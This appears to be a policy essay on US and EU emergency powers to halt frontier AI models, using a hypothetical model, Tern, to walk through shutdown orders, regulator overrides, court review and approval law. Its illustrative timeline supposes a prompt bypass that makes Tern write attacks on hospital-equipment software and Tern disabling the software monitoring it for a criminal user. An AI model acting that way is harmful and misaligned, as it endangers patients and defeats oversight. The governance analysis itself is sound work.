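Neither bill appears to have left committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science. Its Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, published a revised outline on 19 November that would let stronger state laws remain in force, but the full text was still unpublished at the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Kill Switch Act is with the Homeland Security Committee. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when both bills will otherwise lapse.

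Lieu then joins the leadership of a Democratic House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds interest in AI legislation in both parties but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

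### A bypass on the third day

This example assumes that both bills are law and that Marlow is large enough for both to apply. Marlow puts Tern on general release on a Monday morning. At 9 a.m. on Thursday, a security firm shows Marlow a prompt that gets Tern to write working attacks on the software that runs hospital equipment. This is hour 0 in the table. The events in the table are invented, but the deadlines come from the bills.

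| Hour | Under the FRONTIER Act | Under the AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Marlow has no duty to report, because a bypass alone is not a "critical safety incident" | Probably no covered incident, so no power to issue an order |
| 6 | Marlow's verifier reproduces the attack and finds an imminent catastrophic risk; it has until hour 78 to tell the Secretary | No change |
| 12 | The verifier tells the Secretary, who gives Marlow 12 hours to fix the flaw | No change |
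| 24 | Marlow has no fix; the Secretary blocks this kind of code for everyone except listed defenders | No change |
| 30 | The order continues | Marlow finds that Tern, working for a criminal, has disabled the software monitoring it; this is a covered incident, which Marlow must report by hour 390 |
| 40 | The order continues | Marlow has reported at once, and the Secretary orders it to suspend accounts with that pattern of use |
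| 72 | Marlow finishes a new filter and asks the Secretary to lift the order | Marlow finishes the same filter, but the bill sets no procedure for lifting the order |
| 88 | The request is pending | Last chance to petition the Secretary to reconsider |
| 208 | The request is pending | Reply due to a petition filed at hour 88; silence counts as refusal |
| 408 | Reply due to the request | The order continues |
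| 1,104 | The provisional order lapses, if a final one has not replaced it | The order continues |

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials can act within a day to stop a model. The Secretary must lift the order once Marlow meets the criteria stated in it, but has 14 days to decide whether Marlow has met them. If Marlow repaired Tern on the third day, it could wait until the seventeenth for an answer. A deadline of two or three days would suit a narrow repair better.

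Marlow would probably object, as Anthropic did in June, that rival models write the same attacks. The FRONTIER Act does not make clear whether this objection would succeed. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", which favours Marlow if anyone can buy the same help elsewhere. But the bill's separate exemption for public information covers only information that comes from a source other than a foundation model. Congress should settle this before an emergency, because any developer in Marlow's position would raise the same objection.

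Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could act in the first 30 hours only by arguing that a tricked model is pursuing an unintended goal. Marlow, Tern's developer, would answer that Tern was following its user's instructions. Marlow might also claim that the bill does not cover it yet, because the revenue test is based on what "such technology" earned in the previous calendar year and Tern has been on sale for three days. That argument fails if "such technology" includes Marlow's older models, which the drafters could easily have made explicit.

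### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act takes a slower approach. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use Article 93 to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk when its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU. Before making a request, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any resulting commitments legally binding.

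Although the power is worded as a "request", a provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the limit would be $300 million. Penalties at the FRONTIER Act's daily maximum would add up to that sum in 30 days for a single violation, and penalties at the Kill Switch Act's daily maximum would do so in 15 days.

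Article 93 sets no deadline for the Commission to act and no expiry date for a restriction. It governs a model's availability on the European market, so it would not stop a training run. It seems better suited to a provider that persistently neglects a known risk than to an urgent problem such as a newly discovered bypass. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have publicly restricted or withdrawn any model under it.

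### What an order cannot reach

An order works on computers that Marlow controls, so it cannot recall published weights. The FRONTIER Act binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. A cloud company that runs Tern for Marlow would probably be in this last group, but a thief or a stranger with a private copy would not.

An order under the FRONTIER Act can also miss imitations. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it covers modified versions of Tern, and models trained substantially on Tern's outputs if they are developed after the order. A rival that had copied Tern's abilities this way a week earlier could keep using its model. An order also cannot retrieve attack code that Tern has already written, so hospitals still have to repair their software, and the order mainly gives them time to do it.

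A late shutdown order causes more disruption because customers have come to depend on the model. If switching Tern off three days after release caused only 0.5 in disruption losses, a shutdown would be worthwhile if the chance that the flaw was real exceeded 3%. If those losses were 9 after two years, the chance would have to exceed 20%. Keeping an earlier version on standby reduces the losses, provided that it does not have the same flaw. Marlow should have to rehearse changing to that version before release, since neither Marlow nor its customers will want to try it for the first time during an attack.

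### Returning a model to service

Marlow's new filter has to stop variations of the bypass as well as the prompt the security firm found. By the same arithmetic as for a staged release, 300 varied attempts without a success would rule out a success rate above about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts, which is feasible if software generates them. The order could specify the number of attempts and the acceptable rate so that Marlow knows what it has to achieve.

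Officials should also search Tern's records for anyone who used the bypass before Marlow learned of it. That search depends on the records being kept, which is a good reason to copy the Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve records into any final law. The FRONTIER Act allows the Secretary to lift an order in part, so access could return first to defenders, then to existing customers, and last to new accounts, which officials know least about.

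### When an emergency power becomes a licence

A developer that fears an emergency order has reason to seek officials' consent before release, even if no law requires it. Suppose an order would stop Tern for 45 days, while an informal review would delay it by 10 days and remove any risk of an order. Marlow will accept the review if it thinks the chance of an order is above 10/45, or about 22%. The Secretary would then be licensing models without issuing any orders. The Center for American Progress saw the June order as a threat of this kind, which backed up later requests.

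The threat of a shorter order gives Marlow less reason to accept the review. If an order could last only 14 days, Marlow would accept only when the chance of an order was above 71%. A legislature could let the first order run for two weeks and require the full written finding for anything longer. It could also require orders to be published promptly. The FRONTIER Act makes the Secretary publish final orders, but provisional ones go only to Congress.

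The FRONTIER Act contains several better protections. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts. Federal officials, including the president, could limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through Section 8, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. The clause covers actions whose "purpose or effect" is to restrict a model, so it might cover an informal request like the one OpenAI received over GPT-5.6.

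But this protection depends on the reason officials give. When Lutnick lifted the June controls, he cited "diversion risks", and a future Secretary could use export law again for the same reason. Congress could close this gap by requiring written reasons and an expiry date for any federal order that halts a model's general use, whichever statute officials rely on. It could also forbid officials from demanding anything unrelated to the stated danger, such as promises about later models.

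The exclusivity clause would also conflict with the Kill Switch Act, which does not mention section 8. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, an order from the Secretary of Homeland Security based on an imminent catastrophic risk would be unenforceable, though a single cross-reference would fix this.

The Kill Switch Act gives officials less leverage before release, because they have to wait for an incident, but it may give them more afterwards. Models fairly often do things their developers did not intend, so a Secretary could probably find a covered incident for any widely used model and issue an order with no end date. Giving orders an expiry date and requiring a minimum level of danger would answer most of this objection.

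The FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophic risk sets a high minimum, which excludes a flaw likely to injure 40 people and do $900 million of damage. An approval procedure can cover smaller dangers like this if the terms of the approval name the events that oblige Marlow to restrict Tern and the function Marlow must switch off first.

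## Reviewing and overriding the regulator's decision

Emergency orders, ordinary refusals and approvals can all be mistaken, so someone other than the official who made the decision may have the power to change it. In an internal appeal, a more senior official in the same agency reviews the case. The FDA, for example, lets companies take scientific disputes up its chain of command and aims to answer within 30 days. A court checks whether the regulator obeyed the law and had evidence for its conclusion. If not, the court normally sends the decision back to the regulator instead of judging the product's safety itself. A minister or president with an override can replace the regulator's judgement with their own, for political as well as technical reasons. A legislature can do the same by passing a law about a single product.

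Each of these powers can apply to refusals, approvals or both. Marlow would contest a refusal of Tern and could afford the lawyers. Approvals have no such obvious opponent. A rival might object, but the people Tern could harm may not know they are at risk, and a court may find that they lack standing (a sufficient personal stake to sue).

### How an override moves the standard

In the proposal game, Marlow wanted safeguards of 20 for Tern, the regulator wanted 70, and a refusal meant a ban (100). Marlow proposed 40, the lowest level the regulator would accept.

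If a minister can reverse a refusal but, like the regulator, cannot change Marlow's plan, Marlow needs only one of them to agree. If the minister's ideal is 65, a ban is 35 points away, so she accepts anything from 30 up and Marlow proposes 30. If her ideal is 35, she prefers any plan to a ban, and Marlow gets its own ideal of 20.

If the minister can instead veto approvals, Marlow needs both the regulator and the minister to agree. A minister whose ideal is 85 accepts nothing below 70, so Marlow has to propose 70.

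| Who can overrule the regulator | Lowest level that person accepts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 40 |
| Someone with an ideal of 65, for refusals | 30 | 30 |
| Someone with an ideal of 35, for refusals | 0 | 20 |
| Someone with an ideal of 85, for approvals | 70 | 70 |

A minister who can reverse only refusals never makes the outcome stricter, however cautious she is, and one who can reverse only approvals never makes it more lenient. If she holds both powers, the minimum she would accept replaces the regulator's. A minister who can overrule the regulator therefore partly sets the standard, even if she never uses the power. The effect can be large even when the two officials nearly agree. For example, a minister five points more lenient than the regulator lowers the outcome by ten points.

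Courts are harder to include in the game because a judge is not supposed to have a preferred level of safeguards. Suppose a court has some chance of reversing any refusal. Marlow could propose 20, let the regulator refuse, and sue. It would lose nothing if it won the case and 80 if it did not, whereas it would certainly lose 20 by proposing 40. Suing is therefore worthwhile only if Marlow's chance of winning is above 75%, or higher if the case is slow. Court review should thus constrain a regulator that has plainly broken the law more than one that is merely strict.

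### The health secretary and the FDA

In February 2011 the drug company Teva asked the FDA to let girls under 17 buy Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive, without a prescription. The agency's reviewers concluded that these girls could use it properly without a doctor's help, and the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, agreed (Hamburg, *Statement from FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg, M.D. on Plan B One-Step*, 2011). But on the morning of 7 December, Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius directed her to refuse the application. Sebelius said in a statement that the studies lacked enough data to support nonprescription sales to all girls of 16 and younger (SCVNews, *HHS Secretary on Denial of Over-the-Counter Morning-After Pill for Girls Under 17*, 2011).

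Sebelius relied on her general authority to carry out the drug law. A minister may therefore be able to override a regulator even if no clause explicitly grants that power, because the legislature put the regulator inside her department.

Judge Edward Korman eventually undid her decision indirectly. According to *Judge Demolishes FDA's Plan B Appeal, Claims Agency Actions Undermining Public Confidence* (Gaffney, 2013), he had no power to review the refusal of Teva's application. But a few days after that refusal, the FDA also denied a 2001 petition from health groups to make this kind of contraceptive available without a prescription, and he could review that denial. On 5 April 2013 he ordered the FDA to grant the petition within 30 days.

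Courts usually defer to a drug regulator's expertise. *Federal Court Orders FDA to Approve OTC Emergency Contraception Without Restrictions* (Yeshua and Karst, 2013) explains that Judge Korman did not, because Health Secretary Sebelius had forced the decision on the FDA against its own judgement. He called her motive obviously political. The challengers also pointed out that the FDA had told the manufacturer it could skip certain studies of whether buyers understood the label. The government's lawyers replied that Sebelius had not been at that meeting. Their reply is a warning for any scheme in which developers and officials agree on tests in advance, since a more senior official may not feel bound by the agreement.

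The government appealed. While the appeal was pending, the appeals court let it keep restricting the one-pill product but not the older two-pill version, according to *Obama Administration Gives Up Fight Over PLAN B* (Karst, 2013). Days later the government abandoned the case, and on 20 June the FDA approved Plan B One-Step without an age limit, the Guttmacher Institute reports. The challengers won more than 18 months after Sebelius stepped in, and a frontier model could be obsolete after a delay that long.

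### The Endangered Species Committee

Under the US Endangered Species Act, if wildlife officials find that a federal project would jeopardise a protected species, the project has to change or stop unless a committee of senior officials exempts it. Congress added this override in 1978, after the Supreme Court halted the Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish called the snail darter. The committee refused to exempt the dam, but Congress exempted it by statute in 1979.

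The Endangered Species Committee needs at least five votes to grant an ordinary exemption. Its members must find, among other things, that the project has no reasonable alternative and that its benefits clearly outweigh those of protecting the species. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that the law barred White House staff from lobbying members in private. The committee had met only three times before 2026, and one exemption had taken effect, according to KIOS's *U.S. exempts oil industry from protecting Gulf animals, for 'national security'* (2026).

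The Act also obliges the committee to grant an exemption if the defense secretary finds that national security requires one. Nobody had used this provision until March 2026, when Pete Hegseth requested an exemption for all oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico, arguing that environmental lawsuits threatened production. Reuters' *Gulf Drillers Win Exemption From Species Law* (2026) reported that all six members voted for it and said they were obliged to. One affected species is Rice's whale, which has about 51 survivors, according to an estimate given by KIOS.

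In June a judge dismissed a challenge to the government's 2025 analysis of Gulf drilling because the exemption had made the case moot (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). In November a court in Washington dismissed three suits against the exemption itself because only appeals courts may hear them (RTTNews, 2026, *Court Dismisses More Challenges To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling*). Environmental groups had already withdrawn their petitions in an appeals court. The case still pending there was brought by oil and gas interests and concerns whether the committee may attach protective conditions to an exemption. The hearing is set for 6 January 2027 (Nossaman, 2026, *God Squad Litigation Update*). Eight months after the vote, no court appears to have decided whether national security required the exemption.

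An AI statute with a similar clause would let one official override every refusal, regardless of the majority required under the ordinary procedure. A safer statute would make the security finding open to review and name the court that hears the challenge.

Judges have deferred less to officials where the law does not make an official's finding decisive. Five courts let offshore wind projects continue despite stop-work orders that cited national security, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Orders US Defense Department to Resume Review of Wind Energy Projects* (2026). Law360's *Feds' Wind Farm National Security Claim Faces Skepticism* reports that some judges suggested the government was not making the security claim in good faith.

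### What Congress can reverse

The Center for American Progress wants any federal restriction on a model to be subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override, whichever statute officials use to impose it. The Constitution limits the form an override can take.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a "legislative veto" that let either house of Congress cancel a suspension of deportation by its own vote. An immigration judge had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, and the House of Representatives canceled the suspension in 1975. The Court held that to change someone's legal rights, Congress has to pass a measure through both houses and present it to the president.

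Congress therefore cannot give itself, or one of its committees, the power to reverse a decision on Tern by a simple resolution. It could pass a law about Tern, as it did for the Tellico Dam, and could set up a fast procedure for passing such laws. The Congressional Review Act already provides a fast procedure for cancelling new regulations, but not for decisions about a single company's product.

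The president could still veto a measure lifting the restriction, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the measure, and the House's vote of 248 to 181 to override the veto fell short of two-thirds.

What Marlow can get depends on the majority the legislature needs to override a refusal. Suppose legislators' ideals are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A member prefers a plan at level x to a ban if their ideal is below (x + 100)/2. With a simple majority, Marlow can propose 20, and the legislature would override a refusal. With a two-thirds rule, Marlow has to propose 33. If an override takes 70% or more, it has no effect on the outcome, and Marlow has to propose 40 to satisfy the regulator.

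Congress could have more influence if every restriction expired after a fixed period, say 60 days, unless a new law extended it. This would comply with *Chadha* because the restriction would end under the original statute. But a deadlock in Congress would then allow the model's release, whereas it would keep the model off the market if lifting the restriction required a vote. Like approval by silence, automatic release would suit hosted models much better than published weights.

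The Center for American Progress proposes court review and an override only for restrictions, so these checks could lower the standard but never raise it. They would also do little about the favouritism the think tank fears. Disclosure would help with both problems if it covered approvals too.

Disclosure seems the more useful of the two proposals. It requires no vote, can happen within days, and gives courts and legislators something to examine. A full account of a flaw could help attackers before the developer repairs it, so officials might need to withhold the technical details until then. They could still publish the order at once, with its legal basis, the name of the official who signed it and the date it ends.

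### Whether an approval law would survive in court

A developer could also challenge the approval requirement as a whole. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before publication. Whether releasing a model counts as speech is unsettled. Mark and Scher think that weights are probably not protected as speech, because they are instructions to a machine and people cannot read them as an exchange of ideas. Protection probably does cover training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, as well as text that people produce with a model. They advise legislators to draft laws as if courts will protect models strongly.

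Even then, Mark and Scher argue, approval could survive, because courts treat licensing more leniently than an outright ban on publication. To justify such a ban, the government has to prove that publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. It failed to prove this in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers. A licensing scheme needs four safeguards instead, which courts developed partly in a 1965 case about film censorship in Maryland:

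- clear standards for approval and refusal
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

An approval law should have clear standards, deadlines and access to the courts, whether or not courts treat releasing a model as speech. The June order against Anthropic had no published standard and no deadline, so it would have been hard to defend if a court had treated the release of Fable 5 as speech.

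The burden on the government is harder to reconcile with a law that makes Marlow prove Tern safe. A statute could require Marlow to supply the tests and the regulator to justify in court any refusal based on them. There is some support for relieving the regulator of even that burden. In a 1990 case about licences for sexually oriented businesses in Dallas, three justices reasoned that the city did not need to carry the burden because it was not judging the content of what each business sold.

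The distinction between content and conduct would matter for AI too. A test of whether Tern can escape its containment is about conduct, but a test of whether it will write instructions for making a pathogen looks more like a rule about content. For the second test, a court might require the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think the government could succeed. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. They expect biological weapons to fit this precedent better than loss of control, which some judges may find too abstract.

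This argument is reasonable, but no court has tested it on a frontier model. Its strength also depends on what officials demand. A condition about Tern's political opinions would be very hard to defend, and the Center for American Progress worries that officials might impose one in secret.

The other main challenge is to the regulator's authority. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to settle a question of major economic or political significance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their own statutes. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could require approval for frontier models in general. They also doubt that a president could rely on the Defense Production Act, the basis for Biden's 2023 order, because the Act is meant to secure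 supplies for national defence.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) predicts that courts would immediately stop a mandatory permit system without a plausible statutory basis. A voluntary system is harder to challenge because a company that agrees to a request has no order to take to court. Rozenshtein found the export-control basis for the June order plausible but still thought Congress would have to set standards and a process.

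Congress could meet the objection about authority by naming the powers it is granting, such as the power to refuse permission for a training run or for the publication of weights, without listing every test. But the regulator would then have to turn that authority into detailed rules. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment takes at least another 30, and review of the final rule can take 90 more. Together these steps can take seven months, in addition to the time needed to draft the rules.

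Mark and Scher propose that Congress exempt AI approval rules from steps such as public comment. That would help the regulator keep up with the technology, but public comment can expose vague standards before they bind anyone. As a compromise, the regulator could change a technical threshold immediately and take comments afterwards.

The Constitution also protects a developer that already has permission. Mark and Scher expect courts to require a hearing before the regulator withdraws a licence, except when the danger is imminent. An expiry date limits this protection, because Marlow would have no right to assume that a licence would continue past that date.

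### Reasons, deadlines and evidence

An official who must publish written reasons for an override will face more criticism for using it. Suppose the minister counts the criticism for reversing the regulator as a loss of ten points. If her ideal is 65, she will now reverse a refusal only if Marlow's plan is at 40 or above. The regulator would have accepted such a plan anyway, so the override has no effect. If her ideal is 35, she still allows Marlow a plan at 20. Written reasons can therefore discourage interference over small differences, but they are weak protection when the minister and the regulator are far apart. The law could also require the regulator's own findings to appear beside the minister's reasons. In the contraception case, Hamburg's statement made clear what the FDA had decided.

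An override also needs a deadline. If a minister could reverse an approval at any time, Marlow could never rely on it, and the minister could use the threat of reversal to get concessions on unrelated matters. Two weeks would probably be enough, since emergency powers can deal with dangers that appear later.

Courts must be able to review a regulator's failure to decide as well as its decisions, or officials could retaliate against an applicant by leaving its application unanswered. For example, a 2011 law gives the Pentagon 75 days for a preliminary review of a proposed wind turbine site, but by May 2026 its reviews had stopped. Environmental groups and others sued that month. Defence officials argued that drones had created new threats, but on 6 August a judge ordered the Pentagon to resume its reviews and report on its progress every 30 days, The Maritime Executive reports. The deadline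 worked because the plaintiffs could enforce it in court, but that took over two months, so an AI statute should give the court a deadline too.

Review is harder when evidence is secret. President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the government had to show Ralls the unclassified evidence behind the order and let it reply. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The government had filed classified material, but the Court said it relied only on the public record.

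For Tern, officials could show Marlow the conversations in which the model failed a test while withholding how an intelligence agency might exploit the failure. British courts sometimes appoint a lawyer with security clearance to contest secret evidence on a party's behalf, though the lawyer generally cannot discuss the evidence with that party after seeing it. This is better than leaving the evidence unchallenged, but Marlow's engineers, who are most likely to spot a technical mistake in it, would not see it.

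The law must also specify whether Tern stays blocked during an appeal. If Tern would lead its rivals for nine months and the appeal takes six, Marlow would lose two-thirds of that lead even if it won. For a hosted model, a court could allow a limited release during the appeal, just as the appeals court treated the two versions of the contraceptive differently. A refusal to let Marlow publish weights should stay in force, because publication would leave the court with nothing to decide. For the same reason, approval to publish weights should take effect only after a short delay, so that an opponent has time to ask a court to stop it.
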